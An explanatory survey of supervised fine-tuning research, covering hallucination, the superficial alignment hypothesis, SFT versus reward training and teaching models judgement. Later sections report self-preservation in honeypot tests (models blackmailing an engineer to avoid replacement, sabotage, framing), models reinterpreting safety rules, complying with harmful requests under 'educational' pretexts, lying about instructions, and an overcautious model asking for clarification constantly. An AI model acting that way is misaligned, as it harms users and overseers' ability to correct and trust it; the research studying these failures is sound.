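At the early stopping point, the new labels removed about 35 wrong answers but also about 7 right ones. That tradeoff is excellent for medical advice, though perhaps poor for a trivia quiz. The relabelled model also barely got worse with longer training.

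Deleting the unknown facts prevents most of the damage from long training, but it doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right, so a developer shouldn't keep only the facts the model knows best.

When nobody has the true answers, a developer can check whether the model's sampled answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Disagreement like this is a good reason to write "I don't know" in the demonstration. But the check misses errors the model makes consistently.

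Long answers are harder to fit to the model's knowledge, because a reply about ramipril may contain nine claims that the model knows and one that it doesn't. The developer has to remove or qualify only that one. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes earlier work that filtered out uncertain claims or used the pretrained model's own answers as targets. It also describes teaching the missing facts through further pretraining before SFT. *PRISM* (2026) adds methods that let the model reject demonstrations it can't support. Developers have to repeat this work for each new model, since each knows different things.

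### Rewards that favour guessing

Schulman's remedy was to use demonstrations and rewards for different purposes. Demonstrations can show a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, and reward training can then teach it when to do so. Goldberg explains that demonstrations should come first, as they usually do, because rewards can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it. If reward training has already taught a model to recognize what it doesn't know, a final stage of imitating confident human answers will work against that lesson on every question the model can't answer.

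But the reward has to favor honesty. Gao expected reward training to improve calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, because overconfidence lowers the reward. Yet a chart reprinted by Kalai and colleagues shows that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after reinforcement learning.

They argue that models keep bluffing because most scoring favours guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way, as does the arithmetic check described earlier.

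Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points.

Kang and colleagues had already shown that the scoring makes this difference in practice. They gave a model 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" scored 0, guessing raised the expected score only above 60% confidence, and the model increasingly abstained.

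For longer answers, the score usually comes from a reward model, which has gaps in its knowledge. Schulman noted that human labellers often can't check a claim either, and that ranking two answers doesn't show how much better one is. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's writing scored unfamiliar claims far too high. They trained a second reward model on samples from the pretrained model it was built on. Those samples were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so this reward model learned to score such claims low.

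They then compared models that wrote biographies and plot summaries. After SFT on human-written texts, 47% of the facts in the biographies and 45% of those in the plots were true. Reward training raised these figures to 53% and 54% with the first reward model, and to 64% and 80% with the more cautious one. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right.

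## Whether demonstrations teach style or ability

A model that invents a title when asked about an unfamiliar film has copied its trainers' confidence but not their knowledge. Some researchers think SFT rarely teaches much more than style. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment (SFT and reward training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The internet contains encyclopedia entries, quarrels, exam papers and helpful replies to strangers, and fine-tuning would mostly teach the model to write the helpful replies.

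### A thousand examples

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 demonstrations, nearly all written by people, and used no reward training. They took 400 demonstrations from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a public collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They made the questions as varied as they could, but the answers all had the consistent tone of a helpful assistant.

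Crowd workers then compared the model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written demonstrations. It was weaker where it had seen few examples. Only 13 demonstrations dealt with harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

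People use the hypothesis to mean two things. The weak reading is that a few demonstrations are enough to bring out abilities a pretrained model already has. The strong reading is that fine-tuning can't add new ones. LIMA is good evidence for the weak reading, but the strong one doesn't follow from it. Even if a thousand examples can turn a model into a decent travel adviser, a hundred thousand might still teach it something new.

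The strong reading still has supporters. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), SFT on 1,000 examples of reasoning brought a model level with OpenAI's o1-preview. The paper's explanation is that the model could already reason and had only learned to write its reasoning out, and that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability that pretraining didn't supply. But *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that nobody had defined "ability" precisely, so supporters cite quite different kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, or that a good prompt is enough without any training.

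### Copying ChatGPT

LIMA's main evidence was crowd workers' preferences. In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* how badly such preferences can mislead. They used ChatGPT as the demonstrator and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of its output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online.

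At first the copies looked excellent. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and rated around 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, the copies scored no higher than the pretrained models they came from, and sometimes lower. These are the percentages for Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%:

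| Demonstrations, all written by ChatGPT | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

The targeted demonstrations helped a lot, which Gudibande and colleagues take as a sign that copying one skill is far easier than copying everything. But the test only accepts an answer that matches the reference exactly, so a model that has learned to chat may lose points for putting the right name in a paragraph. And 6,000 questions can't have covered many of the facts in the test, so the targeted training probably taught the models to give short answers from what they already knew. If so, both the fall and the rise in scores were partly due to changes in answer format, as the weak reading would predict.

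The raters were misled because the copies had learned the features of ChatGPT's answers that a non-expert can see. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the pretrained model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT on a second attempt 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the pretrained model to 98% for the most heavily trained copy. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, a copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the substance was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the algorithms would have to look them up to notice the errors. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, so it was no better as a judge.

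These models are now small and old, and the result depends on the large gap between them and ChatGPT. Using a larger pretrained model improved the copies much more than adding demonstrations did. The warning about evaluation is less dated. If a developer ended training with a few hundred polished human answers and then asked crowd workers whether the model had improved, the workers might well say yes even if only its style had changed.

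Manner can be worth having, though. The copies also picked up ChatGPT's reluctance to produce toxic text.

### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how alignment changes which tokens a model chooses. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 prompts. At every position in each answer, they gave the pretrained version of the same model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token.

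The pretrained model's first choice matched the aligned model's token 77.7% of the time, and the aligned model's token was among the pretrained model's top three 92.2% of the time. The two models mostly agreed on the facts in an answer. They differed most on words like "Thank", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". The differences were also largest at the start of an answer and faded as it went on.

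This result shows less than it seems to, because at each position the pretrained model was given everything the aligned model had written so far. If its first choice matched 77.7% of the time at every position, a pretrained model writing on its own would depart from the aligned answer after three or four tokens on average, and sooner if the differences cluster at the start.

Counting tokens has the same problem as the SFT loss. In the 200-token answer where one token decides the advice, training could reverse the advice by changing only half a percent of the tokens. A model that starts with "I cannot" where it used to start with "Sure" is refusing a request it used to accept, even though words like "sorry" and "cannot" may look like matters of style. The token counts are good evidence that the facts in an answer come from pretraining, but much weaker evidence that alignment changes only style.

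Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour without further training. They put a general instruction and three carefully written example answers in front of each question. With this prompt, pretrained models matched or beat some aligned versions of themselves on a broad set of requests.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (NAACL 2025), Lake, Choi and Durrett asked whether an aligned model's answers contain anything that its pretrained version couldn't have produced. They used two families of models with 7 billion parameters and two sets of open-ended questions. Alignment seemed to gather the useful parts of several pretrained answers into one long answer. Asked what to take for a cold, a pretrained model might recommend paracetamol in one attempt, rest and fluids in another, and produce a fragment of code in a third. The aligned model would recommend paracetamol, rest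 and fluids together. On controversial questions, the pretrained Llama 2 mostly answered yes or no, while the aligned version was much more likely to present both sides. The material that aligned answers left out usually wasn't helpful.

They then tried to reproduce the aligned answers by prompting the pretrained model, and measured the overlap in vocabulary on a scale where 1 means identical. On one set of questions, two answers by the aligned Llama 2 to the same question overlapped by 0.34 on average, and the closest of five answers by the prompted model reached 0.33. On the other set, the figures were 0.36 and 0.31.

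The prompt that got this close included a summary of the answer the model was supposed to reproduce. The experiment therefore shows that the pretrained model could write such an answer once it had the gist, but not whether it would have come up with the gist itself. Taking the best of five attempts also makes the match look closer. Still, Lake and colleagues offer a sensible rule that if a prompt can consistently evoke an ability, the model already has it. This rule makes the strong reading testable, because finding an ability that SFT produces and no prompt can evoke would refute it.

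### More demonstrations, fewer mistakes

Open-ended questions are a poor place to look for such an ability, because manner counts for so much in the answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with right answers instead. They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of demonstrations in mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of demonstrations D roughly as

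P ∝ D^(1/b)

with a different b for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many demonstrations would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curve has to flatten before it reaches 100%, but it showed no sign of levelling off after a few hundred examples.

In mathematics, the model had to work through a chain of smaller questions, then give the final answer in a set format. A breakdown of its mistakes shows that about 100 demonstrations fixed most of the formatting errors, while errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Style therefore improved much faster than problem solving, even though the demonstrations and the loss were the same for both.

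Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. Because GPT-4o so often preferred the less accurate copy, its judgments shouldn't settle whether SFT teaches ability.

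These results show that a small set of examples isn't always enough to bring a model to its best performance, but they don't quite refute the strong reading. A model that used to solve a problem once in ten attempts and now solves it nine times in ten is far more useful. Whether it has gained an ability or become more reliable at using one it already had depends on how "ability" is defined. For knowledge, the strong reading is false. Gekhman and colleagues' models memorised facts that pretraining had never taught them, though they did so slowly and became somewhat less accurate on facts they already knew.

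*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that what SFT can teach is limited by the demonstrations, not by supervised learning itself. SFT can teach behaviour that the pretrained model would almost never produce, but only if the demonstrations contain it.

### Does SFT only memorise?

A model that has learned an ability should still be able to use it when the rules change. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two tasks, using a Llama 3.2 model that reads both text and images. One was the card game that Jin and colleagues later used, in which the face cards change value between training and test. The other was finding a route through a real city, where the model chose between compass directions such as "north" in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the new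 rule in both tasks.

Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of compute. These are the scores under the new rules, in per cent, with navigation scored as the share of correct steps.

| Task | Start | After more SFT | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
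| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The collapse in navigation explains why the title became a slogan. But the gains from reward training in the card game were small, and they depended on letting the model try again after a program had pointed out its mistakes. Under the new rule, reward training added 6 points with up to ten rounds of checking, but only half a point with one. It also failed without some SFT first, because the pretrained model rambled and produced nothing the program could score. Nor could it rescue a model that had been given far too much SFT. Jin and colleagues object that Chu and colleagues compared the two methods from a single starting point, and so missed how well the model had done earlier in SFT.

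Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute the failure to generalize to training prompts that never vary. If every prompt says that a king counts as 10, the model can reach the lowest possible loss without using that sentence. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a Qwen model on moves found by a search program, always named up, down, left and right, and then told it to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. It solved none of the puzzles. When they kept the new instruction but accepted only the old words, it solved 93%, so it could still play well and was ignoring the instruction.

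Giving the four moves different random names in every training example fixed the problem. Trained this way with the same loss as before, the model solved between 84% and 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar names.

Even with varied prompts, the models solved only 6% or 7% of the problems under Chu and colleagues' card rule, with kings worth 13. They had learned to read the instruction, but apparently not how to search for a solution with numbers they hadn't practised on. When the demonstrations also included written reasoning, the score rose to 89%, compared with 80% and 76% for reward training on the two models tested.

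That is a strong result for SFT, but the reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained with rewards on each game. They kept only its correct answers. The reward training they compared against was also weak in places. On Sokoban, their reward-trained Llama solved only 43% of the puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also consider how many answers each method trains on. In a typical comparison, reward training samples eight answers to each problem, while SFT gets one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reward training raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem scored lower. SFT on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reward training had seen, came close to 43.8, and it matched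 reward training when they added about 98,000 incorrect answers. They suggest that the incorrect answers helped because they contain many correct steps.

In the best mixture, 90% of the demonstrations came from the reward-trained version of the same model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B. Training on this mixture generalised better than reward training. But format may again explain part of the difference between data sources. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. That is well below random guessing, so its answers were probably in a form the grader couldn't parse.

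Both replies make a convincing case that the SFT loss isn't what stops a model from generalising. Shenfeld and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about forgetting. But in both replies, the most successful demonstrations came largely from a model that had already been through reward training, so these results still depended on that training. Answers written by a human trainer might not work as well. The match between teacher and student also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations by Qwen3-32B caused much more forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, which beat reward-trained models on a hard science test.

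### Long reasoning and who can learn from it

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, give the most detailed picture of when demonstrations carry over to new subjects. They had Qwen3-32B solve about 20,000 mathematics problems with its full reasoning written out, kept only solutions with correct answers, and fine-tuned pretrained models on them for eight passes. They compared this with three other sets of about the same size. The scores, in per cent, are for the pretrained model with 14 billion parameters:

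| Demonstrations | AIME 2024, mathematics | LiveCodeBench, programming | GPQA-Diamond, science | IFEval, following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning, by a model | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Solutions to the same problems, by people | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
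| A number game with long reasoning, by a model | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

In the number game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, which takes a lot of trial and error but no knowledge of science. Practice at it still raised the science score by nine points. The demonstrations can't have taught the model any science, so they must have helped it use what it already knew, perhaps by getting it to try an approach, check the result and go back if it was wrong.

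A habit like checking one's work doesn't fit neatly under either style or ability, because a model can actually check its work or just copy phrases like "wait" and "let me verify". Ren and colleagues saw both when they trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same mathematics demonstrations. The 14-billion-parameter model improved across subjects, and its answers became shorter as training went on. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved very little or got worse, even in mathematics, and its answers stayed long. It seems to have learned to write long answers without learning how to use the extra length to solve problems.

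A supporter of the strong reading could reply that the larger model already had these habits from pretraining, since pretraining text contains many examples of people checking their work. Under Lake and colleagues' rule, one would test this by looking for a prompt that raises the pretrained model's AIME score from 14.7% to near 66%. Ren and colleagues tested their models without any example answers in the prompt, so we can't tell from their results whether such a prompt exists.

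Training on the human-written solutions gave the worst results on most of the tests. These solutions were short, of mixed quality and sometimes missing steps, so the results don't show that people make bad demonstrators. The fairest comparison is with the model-written solutions without reasoning, which were also fairly short but gave better results on every test. Ren and colleagues attribute this to quality. Familiarity could also have contributed, as in the GPT-4o rewriting experiment, because Qwen3-32B writes more like a Qwen3 student than people do. But using DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-32B to write the long reasoning made little difference.

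The results also depended on the length of training. After one pass, the 14-billion-parameter model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, and had become worse at following instructions. With more passes, most of these scores recovered and rose above their starting levels. Anyone who stopped early would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise. Jin and colleagues found the opposite pattern, an early peak followed by decline. Differences in the demonstrations may explain this, since training on human-written solutions in Ren and colleagues' experiment also led to little or no recovery.

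Repetition helped here, although it did harm when demonstrations contained unfamiliar facts. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. A habit like checking recurs in every example, whereas an unfamiliar fact may appear in only one.

Training on long reasoning also made all three of the models tested considerably more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning had a much smaller effect, so the mathematics wasn't the main cause. Before training, the models often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards they tended to begin with a warning, justify complying in their reasoning with phrases like "for educational purposes", and then supply the harmful details. This kind of justification appeared in 6% of responses before training, 31% after training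 on the solutions alone, and 67% after training on the long reasoning.

Ren and colleagues suspect that this is generalisation too. The demonstrations show a solver who keeps looking for a way around obstacles, and when a request is harmful, the obstacle is the model's own inclination to refuse.

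## Whether demonstrations teach judgement

Solutions purely about mathematics made Ren and colleagues' models more willing to help with harmful requests. A solver who keeps looking for another approach could be following the rule "don't give up on a hard problem" or the rule "get round whatever is in the way". As long as the only obstacles are mathematical, both rules lead to the same solutions. Researchers call it underspecification when several rules fit the demonstrations equally well but lead to different behaviour in cases the demonstrations don't cover.

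### One set of answers, several rules

A few hundred replies like the one about ramipril and a cough leave the same sort of gap. A model could learn any of these rules from them:

| Rule | Ramipril, dry cough | Ramipril, swollen tongue | Paracetamol, headache gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone to carry on until a pharmacist says otherwise | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| Tell people to stop only in an emergency | Carry on | Stop, call 999 | Carry on |
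| Weigh what the medicine does for this patient against its risks | Carry on | Stop, call 999 | Stop |

All three rules give the trainers' advice in the first column, so the SFT loss on those replies is the same for all three. A demonstration about the swollen tongue would eliminate the first rule but not the second.

To see what more demonstrations can and can't do, suppose a learner compares two rules, A and B, by Bayes' theorem. After n demonstrations,

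odds of A over B = (odds beforehand) × P(y₁|x₁, A)/P(y₁|x₁, B) × … × P(yₙ|xₙ, A)/P(yₙ|xₙ, B)

If both rules give every demonstrated answer the same probability, each fraction is 1, and even a million more demonstrations of the same kind won't change the odds. A single demonstration can change the odds a lot if the rules disagree about it. If a trainer tells the paracetamol user to stop, and that answer has probability 0.01 under the first rule and 0.99 under the third, the odds shift towards the third rule by a factor of 99.

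The formula shows a developer's two options, although SFT isn't Bayesian inference. The developer can demonstrate cases where the rules give different answers, which requires thinking of those cases in advance. The developer can also change the odds before SFT, for example by training the model on text that explains why the answers are right.

### The reasons for liking cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried the second option with deliberately trivial demonstrations in which an assistant states its taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or because they just like cream cheese.

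The researchers trained two copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1-8B, each on a different set of model-written documents. One set explained the preferences by affordability, the other by an attachment to America. Both copies then went through the same SFT on the cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer the more affordable option in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

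Li and colleagues named the extra stage after its position between pretraining and fine-tuning and after the model spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave.

The effect is less dependable than it looks. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They point out that documents praising American things may make a model more pro-American with or without the cheese demonstrations. Showing that the documents changed what the model learned from the demonstrations therefore requires a combined effect larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Suppose a model takes the pro-American side 50% of the time with neither, 52% with the demonstrations alone, 60% with the documents alone and 70% with both. The separate effects add up to 12 points and the combined effect is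 20, so the interaction is 8 points.

Baines and colleagues measured twelve interactions, one for each combination of six models and two values. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama's interaction was 16 points for America and −4 for affordability. Baines and colleagues had only one training run per condition, whereas Li and colleagues had four. Still, documents about reasons sometimes seem to change what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations, though nobody can yet predict when.

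### Right conduct with few reasons

Tests of agentic misalignment place a model in a fictional scenario where it works on its own, for example as a company's email agent. The model discovers that the company is about to replace it and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful. Some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer in these tests.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mostly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which was almost all chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where stories about an AI facing shutdown often end badly. In one test, misconduct was much more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

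They measured misconduct as an average over three honeypots, which are tests that offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave. The three involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on various demonstrations, all written by models:

| Demonstrations | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Right conduct in scenarios like the test (30 million tokens) | 15% |
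| Right conduct in such scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice on other people's dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

The 15% is the most surprising figure. In each of the roughly 10,000 training transcripts, an assistant turned down a temptation very similar to those in the test, and a language model had checked every transcript. Yet imitating them removed less than a third of the misconduct.

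To get answers with more reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt when generating the demonstrations and deleted it before training. The trained model therefore learned to answer as if it had received the instruction. The most effective instruction described an AI that opposes deception, admits when it is unsure what is right, and argues loudly against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans.

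The reasons were in the visible answer. The researchers had turned off extended thinking, the separate reasoning that some Claude models write before they reply.

But the plainer set also gave reasons. In one of its examples, an AI that inspects ships' propellers reads staff emails suggesting that it sabotage a rival system. It considers its goals at length, then declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity. An answer from the better set spends more of its length on ethical obligations and legitimate ways to object. The sets differed in the quality and amount of reasoning, and perhaps in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues ruled out the number of demonstrations as the explanation by cutting every set to 8,000 transcripts, which gave similar results.

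### Advice on somebody else's dilemma

The advice set is very different from the test, because the user has the dilemma instead of the AI, and the assistant only talks. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act without human approval when they affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay that approval causes, but in 2019 an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to choose a new threshold and explains why the decision belongs to people who know the grid. It asks what went wrong in 2019, and suggests full automation for small, reversible measures and human approval for serious ones.

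Three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. The two models differ in other ways, but this is the pattern we would expect from underspecification. A model trained on near-copies of a test may learn only to behave well in that kind of story, and it would still pass the test.

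To make the advice set, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote scenarios, revised them, and drafted answers with instructions to follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. A fresh copy of the model was then given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. Without this rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. Skipping the revision of the scenarios made almost no difference.

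So the content of the answers mattered a great deal. The reasons may not account for the whole effect, because a rewrite can improve the advice along with the explanation. A cleaner experiment would keep the recommendations word for word and delete only the reasons.

Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on answers it had written itself with the constitution in its prompt. Lake and colleagues hold that a model already has any ability that a prompt can consistently evoke. By that rule, Claude Sonnet 4 had the judgement shown in those answers before training, and the demonstrations made it use that judgement without the prompt. This fits the weak reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The result is still valuable because a company can't rely on every customer to paste in a constitution.

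Answers written by human trainers could contain judgement that no prompt would bring out of the model, but they could also contain wording it would hardly ever use. Such wording seems to have damaged GPT-4o in the experiments on human-written answers. SFT after reward training can clearly improve conduct when the text is close to the model's own, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4. None of these results shows that careful people's reasoned answers would do the same.

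### Learning the specification first

Li and colleagues also applied their method to agentic misalignment. They wrote a specification that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an agent that knows little about its situation shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents discussing this specification, then on single-turn conversations consistent with it.

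For comparison, Li and colleagues used the same kind of conversations without the documents. The conversations included written reasoning, following a procedure based on OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). OpenAI starts with a reasoning model already trained to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety rules in the prompt, has a model reason about them and answer, filters the results, and removes the rules from the prompt. SFT on the remaining examples teaches the model to recall the rules and apply them in its reasoning. Reward training follows, using a reward model that is given the rules. People write the rules, and a model writes the answers. Li and colleagues used only the SFT stage, so their comparison doesn't test the complete method.

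These are the rates of misaligned action, in per cent. The figures in brackets are Baines and colleagues' measurements of the original and released models:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68 (67) | 54 (51) |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48 (48) | 14 (14) |
| Documents, then conversations | 5 (3) | 7 (11) |

The drop for Qwen2.5 is very large and robust. For Qwen3, the conversations alone produced most of the drop, and the documents added only three more points to it in the second set of measurements.

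More demonstrations can also make up for missing documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Training on the documents first gave lower misconduct rates at every size, and matched the results of using 10 to 60 times as many conversations without the documents. With the largest sets, though, Qwen3 got close to zero misconduct from reasoned conversations alone, so the test was too easy to show a difference. A developer with plenty of good demonstrations may gain little from the documents, or may gain something that only a harder test would show.

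Another of their experiments compares reasons with rules more directly. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, about as long as the second, broke them into many sub-rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. The two differed most on what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Because both longer versions gave the model more text about the same rules, this is some of the best evidence that explaining rules has an effect that adding more rules doesn't.

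### What sort of character gives this answer

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation of why training on advice about a power grid could affect whether a model blackmails an engineer. They credit the explanation largely to earlier writers. To predict text, a pretrained model has to represent the aims, beliefs and habits of the people in it. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose responses the model writes. On this account, training on answer y to prompt x makes the Assistant more like whoever would give that answer, so the question to ask of a demonstration is "What sort of character would say y in response to x?"

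The odds formula applies to characters as well as rules. Suppose a model starts with equal odds on two characters, one who cares about the people involved and one who is only afraid of being caught. Both refuse to blackmail the engineer 90% of the time, so any number of bare refusals leaves the odds at 1 to 1. But if the refusals also explain the harm to the engineer and accept that managers may replace the system, the odds can change. If the caring character would write such an answer 60% of the time and the frightened one 10%, one demonstration moves the odds to 6 to 1 and two independent ones to 36 to 1. The difference matters in a scenario where nobody would find out, because the frightened character would then have no reason to refuse.

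Marks and colleagues present several results that fit this account. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it malicious in general, but not if the user in the training prompts asks for insecure code. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of their work for general readers, compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. Documents can also shape the character. One model was trained on paraphrases of a sentence saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, it responded in German, although it had been trained on no demonstrations of this.

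Suppose a developer writes demonstrations to teach a model to keep its instructions confidential. The assistant could say that it can't share them or claim not to know them, and both answers protect the secret equally well. But the second answer is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

A weakness of the account is that it explains results more easily than it predicts them. Someone who writes insecure code might be malicious, careless or new to the job, and we learn which of these the model resembles only after training it. People who give excellent advice don't always follow it, so the account could also have explained a model that gave good advice but still resorted to blackmail. Some evidence from inside models does help. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled the malice caused by insecure code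 was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

Marks and colleagues think that post-training works partly by selecting among existing characters, but they don't know how much of a model's behaviour this explains. They think the claim that fine-tuning amounts to updating odds, as in the example, goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Longer reward training may also produce goals that don't belong to any character, though they hadn't found that the account became less useful during 2025.

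### Whether reasons are one more style

Reasons in an answer are no evidence of judgement, because a model can copy a paragraph of ethical reflection as easily as a numbered list. Before training, a model in one of the blackmail scenarios already wrote that using a man's affair against him was an ethical grey area and might count as blackmail, but it went ahead because the stakes were high. The models that Ren and colleagues trained on long reasoning also often began with a warning before supplying harmful details.

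A team at Google DeepMind saw such features spread readily when it applied similar methods to Gemini 3 Flash. They wanted the model to take a sensible amount of initiative, so they generated examples in which it asked for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" If every demonstration shows a situation that calls for a certain behaviour, the model can reach a low loss by always behaving that way.

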